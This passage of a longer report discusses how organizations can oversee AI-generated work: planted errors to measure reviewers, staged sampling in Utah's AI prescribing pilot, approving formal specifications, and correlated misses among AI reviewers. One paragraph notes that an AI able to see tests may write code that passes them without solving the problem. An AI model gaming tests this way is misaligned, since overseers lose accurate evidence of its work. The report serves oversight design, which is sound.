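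Suppose a screener calls 1,900 slides negative in a month, but 20 of them are abnormal. A random tenth of the 1,900 would contain two of the missed slides on average. A rescreener who recognizes 80 percent of abnormal slides would find at least one miss in about four months out of five. A rescreener who recognizes only 20 percent would find none in two months out of three, and the screener's record would look nearly perfect. The laboratory needs some slides whose correct answer it already knows to tell whether a clean record reflects a good screener or a bad rescreener.

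### Planted errors

Airports create such known answers with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the machine shows that the picture was fake and records a success. If the screener lets the bag through, the machine records a miss and notifies the screener.

An airport can estimate each screener's catch rate during ordinary work by mixing in test bags without telling the screener which ones they are. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its coding agent's permission requests. Without the planted commands, the testers' approvals would have looked like reasonable decisions about mostly harmless requests.

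A firm can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewer missed. Suppose it plants 40 errors in AI-generated drawings, and the reviewer finds 28 of them and 14 real ones. She caught 70 percent of the planted errors. If she caught the same share of the real ones, there were about 20 and she missed about 6. With only 40 planted errors, chance alone could put the 70 percent off by about 14 percentage points either way.

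The estimate depends more heavily on whether the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the firm plants misspelled labels and the real errors are wrong load factors, the reviewer might catch 70 percent of the labels but 35 percent of the load factors. There would then have been about 40 real errors, of which she missed 26. Firms should therefore plant errors that AI has made, including omissions, and keep adding new ones so that reviewers don't learn to recognize the old ones.

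Tests like these may also keep reviewers alert. If one set of drawings in 1,000 has a serious flaw, most reviewers will rarely see one. If flaws are planted in 20 more of every 1,000 sets, reviewers will see one about every 48 sets. The odd-looking detail in the earlier example is five times as common in flawed drawings, so the chance that a set with that detail is flawed rises from about 0.5 percent to about 10 percent, which gives reviewers much more reason to investigate. Feedback may help too, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment.

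An undersized beam planted in a drawing could end up in a building if someone forgot to remove it, a risk airports don't face because their fake guns exist only on the screen. The firm should put planted errors only in a review copy, keep a list of them hidden from the reviewer, and transfer the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the clean original. Review also takes about 2 percent longer if one item in 50 contains a planted error and the firm adds those items to the normal workload.

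Planted errors measure whether the final review works, which a signature or a record of hours can't show. They don't give the reviewer control over the design. One miss is a poor reason to punish a reviewer, because even a careful one who catches 90 percent of errors will miss at least one of ten planted errors about two-thirds of the time. A firm would do better to look at many results and reduce the workload of reviewers whose catch rates fall.

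### Checking everything at first and then a sample

A supervisor normally checks a new employee's work closely and relaxes once it proves reliable. Utah is treating an AI prescriber in a similar way. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began offering adults there AI-issued prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

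1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of the prescriptions every week.

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have used the cream when the physician finds the mistake. In the third, physicians never see most of the prescriptions, so their reviews provide some information about the system but do not amount to approval of each patient's treatment. This last arrangement resembles Florida's requirement that engineers know the technical abilities of the people doing the work, but not its requirement that engineers make or approve the important decisions.

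Utah has set some rules on responsibility. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement lasts a year and is not a state endorsement of the technology. It can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may be a medical device that needs federal review.

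#### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of prescriptions is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no faulty ones is

(1 − p)^n.

If the fault rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding no faults in 300 random cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A reviewer who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* random cases with no faults, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.

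| Random cases reviewed, with no faults | Fault rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This assumes that the reviewer would recognize every fault. If the reviewer catches only half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the fault rate is below about 2 percent. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study succeeded 34 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, and at that rate the limit would be about 3 percent. The company could plant errors to measure how many its reviewer catches, then use the corresponding limit.

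It also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle later. The first 100 patients of a new app are not a random sample, and they may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than the patients who sign up after an advertising campaign.

The physicians in Utah's first stage will probably disagree with the AI at least once anyway. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations. At 96 percent, 100 patients would produce about four disagreements. Some would only be differences of preference between two suitable creams, so the physicians need to record how serious each disagreement was. The company also needs to decide in advance what result would prevent the next stage, because otherwise the first stage would only delay the system's release.

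#### Rare disasters and changing systems

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. If one prescription in 20,000 caused serious harm, a sample of 600 patients would have a 97 percent chance of including no such case. Reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm to show that the rate was probably below one in 10,000. A small unknown risk is tolerable when a treatment might cause a mild rash, but not when a bridge might collapse, and engineers can't build 30,000 bridges to measure how often they fail.

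Utah's pilot deals with this problem mainly by limiting what the AI can do. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne, so its worst likely mistake is much less dangerous than that of a system that can prescribe any drug. Those limits probably protect patients more than the weekly sample does.

The company might also replace the model the day after it writes 300 clean prescriptions, which are evidence only about that model. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 at random, and an update raises the fault rate to 5 percent. Patients then receive about 20 faulty prescriptions a week, but the first weekly sample still has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. If the rate rises only to 1 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Restarting the first stage after every significant update would be safer, but it would also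 give the company a reason to delay useful updates or call them insignificant.

The state's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, caused more controversy. Physicians checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent at random after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged. Nolla Health, by contrast, worked with the medical board before starting.

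One of the board's objections was that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. This objection applies to sampling in general. A physician who samples the renewals might find that each one followed the rules and still not learn that a patient should have changed drugs, because nobody examined the patient. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, but whether it is a good objection depends on what the AI is allowed to prescribe and whether continuous review would be more than a quick signature.

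### Approving a specification instead of the output

An approver who can't check everything can sometimes check something smaller that matters more. In software, a person might approve the tests and the specification, which states what the program must do, and let machines check whether the code meets them. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a computer can check a formal proof completely.

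*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a proof checked by the program Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. With *n* variables there are 2^n choices, and the hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. The refutation is a method that takes 2^(o(n)) time, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

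Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A person who trusts Lean does not have to read those steps, but still has to read the formal statement being proved and the definitions it uses, because Lean can't check that the statement means what people think it means.

A small mistake in a definition could make the result worthless. For example, *n* has to be the number of variables. If the formal statement used *n* for the number of bits needed to write the puzzle down, the old method of trying every choice would already satisfy it. Writing down the names of *v* different variables takes at least about v × log v bits, so 2^v grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in the length of the puzzle. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, even though the proof would show nothing new. A reader also has to check that the definition of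 time counts every step of the method and that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. The last check is quick because Lean can list the assumptions a theorem depends on.

These checks take expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them is a good use of scarce human time. It also lets people review the most important decision in the work, which is what to prove.

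Engineers could divide some of their work in the same way. Kimura, from the earlier parking lot example, might specify the storm the drains must handle, where water may leave the site and how deep it may get on the pavement. Software could then check every pipe in every version of the design against those requirements. She would have made the main decisions before the drawings were complete, which is the part of responsible charge she can't fulfill by reviewing them late. If approving the requirements and tests took an hour per project, and a full check of the drawings took six, she could handle 30 projects in a 30-hour week instead of 5.

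But a specification for a parking lot has to describe the world accurately, and a computer can't prove that it does. The design might meet every requirement for a ten-year storm, but the rainfall figure for that storm might come from an outdated table. The specification might also omit the need for grates over the drain openings, and the software could then approve a drain that a child could fall into. Experienced engineers know about grates, so this approach still depends on people who have designed drainage themselves.

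Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought of, which is why the automatic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed the silent errors. An AI that can see the tests may also write code that passes them without solving the general problem. It helps to hide some tests from the AI and to have a person write the most important ones.

AI could write the specification too, and then the approver would be approving AI output again. That may still be an improvement if the specification is two pages long and she reads it, but a 200-page specification leaves her with the same problem as before.

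Kimura could not yet seal plans on this basis, because the NCEES model rules require her to review the final document. A board that wanted to allow it would have to decide which checks a machine may perform. Kimura should also state what she approved when she signs. Like the truss engineers' statements in North Carolina, hers could specify that she set the requirements and that a named program checked the pipes, as long as some person or company took responsibility for the program.

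### AI reviewers and the errors they share

Most work has no formal proof for Lean to check, so organizations are turning to AI reviewers. Before its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional AI check of their papers and did not share the results with the committee. Reviewers for the 2027 conference may use AI, but only to support their own judgment, and must describe in each review how they used it. Fortnow thinks AI has become much better at checking proofs, so overworked committee members can concentrate on whether a paper is interesting.

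It is sensible to have an AI reviewer list possible mistakes and a person check them. The list gives the person specific things to check, and the AI doesn't get tired by the fiftieth paper. The main danger is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced the work.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. But suppose neither can recognize a particular kind of error, such as a missing safety feature, and that this kind makes up 15 percent of all errors. Each then misses all of those and about 6 percent of the rest. Both would still miss about 15.3 percent of all errors. Ten approvals would look very reassuring, but adding eight more reviewers of the same kind would not get the figure below 15 percent.

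Using models from different companies should help, and Wu and colleagues found that it did for medical advice. It is not a complete solution, because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and even unrelated models will make the same mistake if given the same wrong soil report. A conventional structural program or a new measurement at the site can catch errors that a second language model would share.

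An organization can find out how often its AI reviewers miss the same errors by planting errors and recording which ones each reviewer misses. It should also have people check a random sample of the work that every AI reviewer passed, because checking only flagged work would not reveal what all the reviewers overlook.

AI review supports a licensee's final review, but it can't replace the licensee, who must be able to change the design and answer for it. It may also narrow the licensee's review, as it did for the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. One remedy is to give human reviewers a different task from the AI's, such as looking for omissions or comparing the design with the site.

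### Cost, evasion and competition

The measures protect different things, and people can get around each of them.

| Measure | Part of responsible charge it supports | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the work | Being able to explain the decisions | Rehearse a script written by AI |
| Workload limit | Time for the final review | Sign under a colleague's name |
| Planted errors | A final review that finds errors | Plant errors that are easy to find |
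| Staged sampling | Knowing the abilities of whoever does the work | Change the model after the test |
| Approving a specification | Making the main decisions before the work is complete | Have AI write the specification and sign it unread |
| AI reviewer | Help with the final review | Choose a reviewer that rarely objects |

None of these rules gives the approver the authority to refuse. A screener who stays within the daily limit, or an engineer who finds a planted error, still needs an employer who will stop the work when they find a real error.

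Combining measures makes evasion harder. A person who signs under a colleague's name could not easily explain the work, and a firm could not rely on planting only easy errors if the regulator supplied some too. Dated records also help, whether they are written evaluations like New York's or automatic logs of how long the approver had each file open, though an approver can leave a file open without reading it.

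The most serious objection to workload limits is the delay and expense they would cause. In the earlier example of 50 sets of drawings a week, a limit that guaranteed a full check would mean long delays or far more engineers. If the AI was already more accurate than most engineers, some clients would wait months for a check that added little. Strict limits are therefore easiest to justify where errors are dangerous and hard to reverse. Where errors are easy to correct, an organization could use sampling and planted errors, and stop asking anyone to sign items that nobody has checked.

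Careful review is also hard to maintain when competitors don't pay for it. The AI renewals in Utah cost patients $4 each, according to Dinsmore. At $150 an hour, a physician's time would use up that fee in 96 seconds. A company that had a physician properly review every renewal would have to charge more, and would probably lose customers to one that reviewed only 10 percent of them.

The slide limit avoids this problem within the United States because it applies to every laboratory that screens these slides. No laboratory can legally lower its prices by letting screeners examine 300 a day. A conference can't set limits for its competitors. Authors who reach STOC's limit of five can submit elsewhere, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 submissions per author. STOC can still protect its own committee's time, but another committee may have to review the extra papers.

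Licensing boards are better placed than conferences to enforce a limit, because a builder who needs a seal in Texas can't get a valid one from an engineer who isn't licensed there. A board could set a limit for all its licensees, so a client could not avoid it by changing engineers. The board would have to collect the number of documents each engineer seals, which none of the disciplinary lists from Texas or Washington includes.
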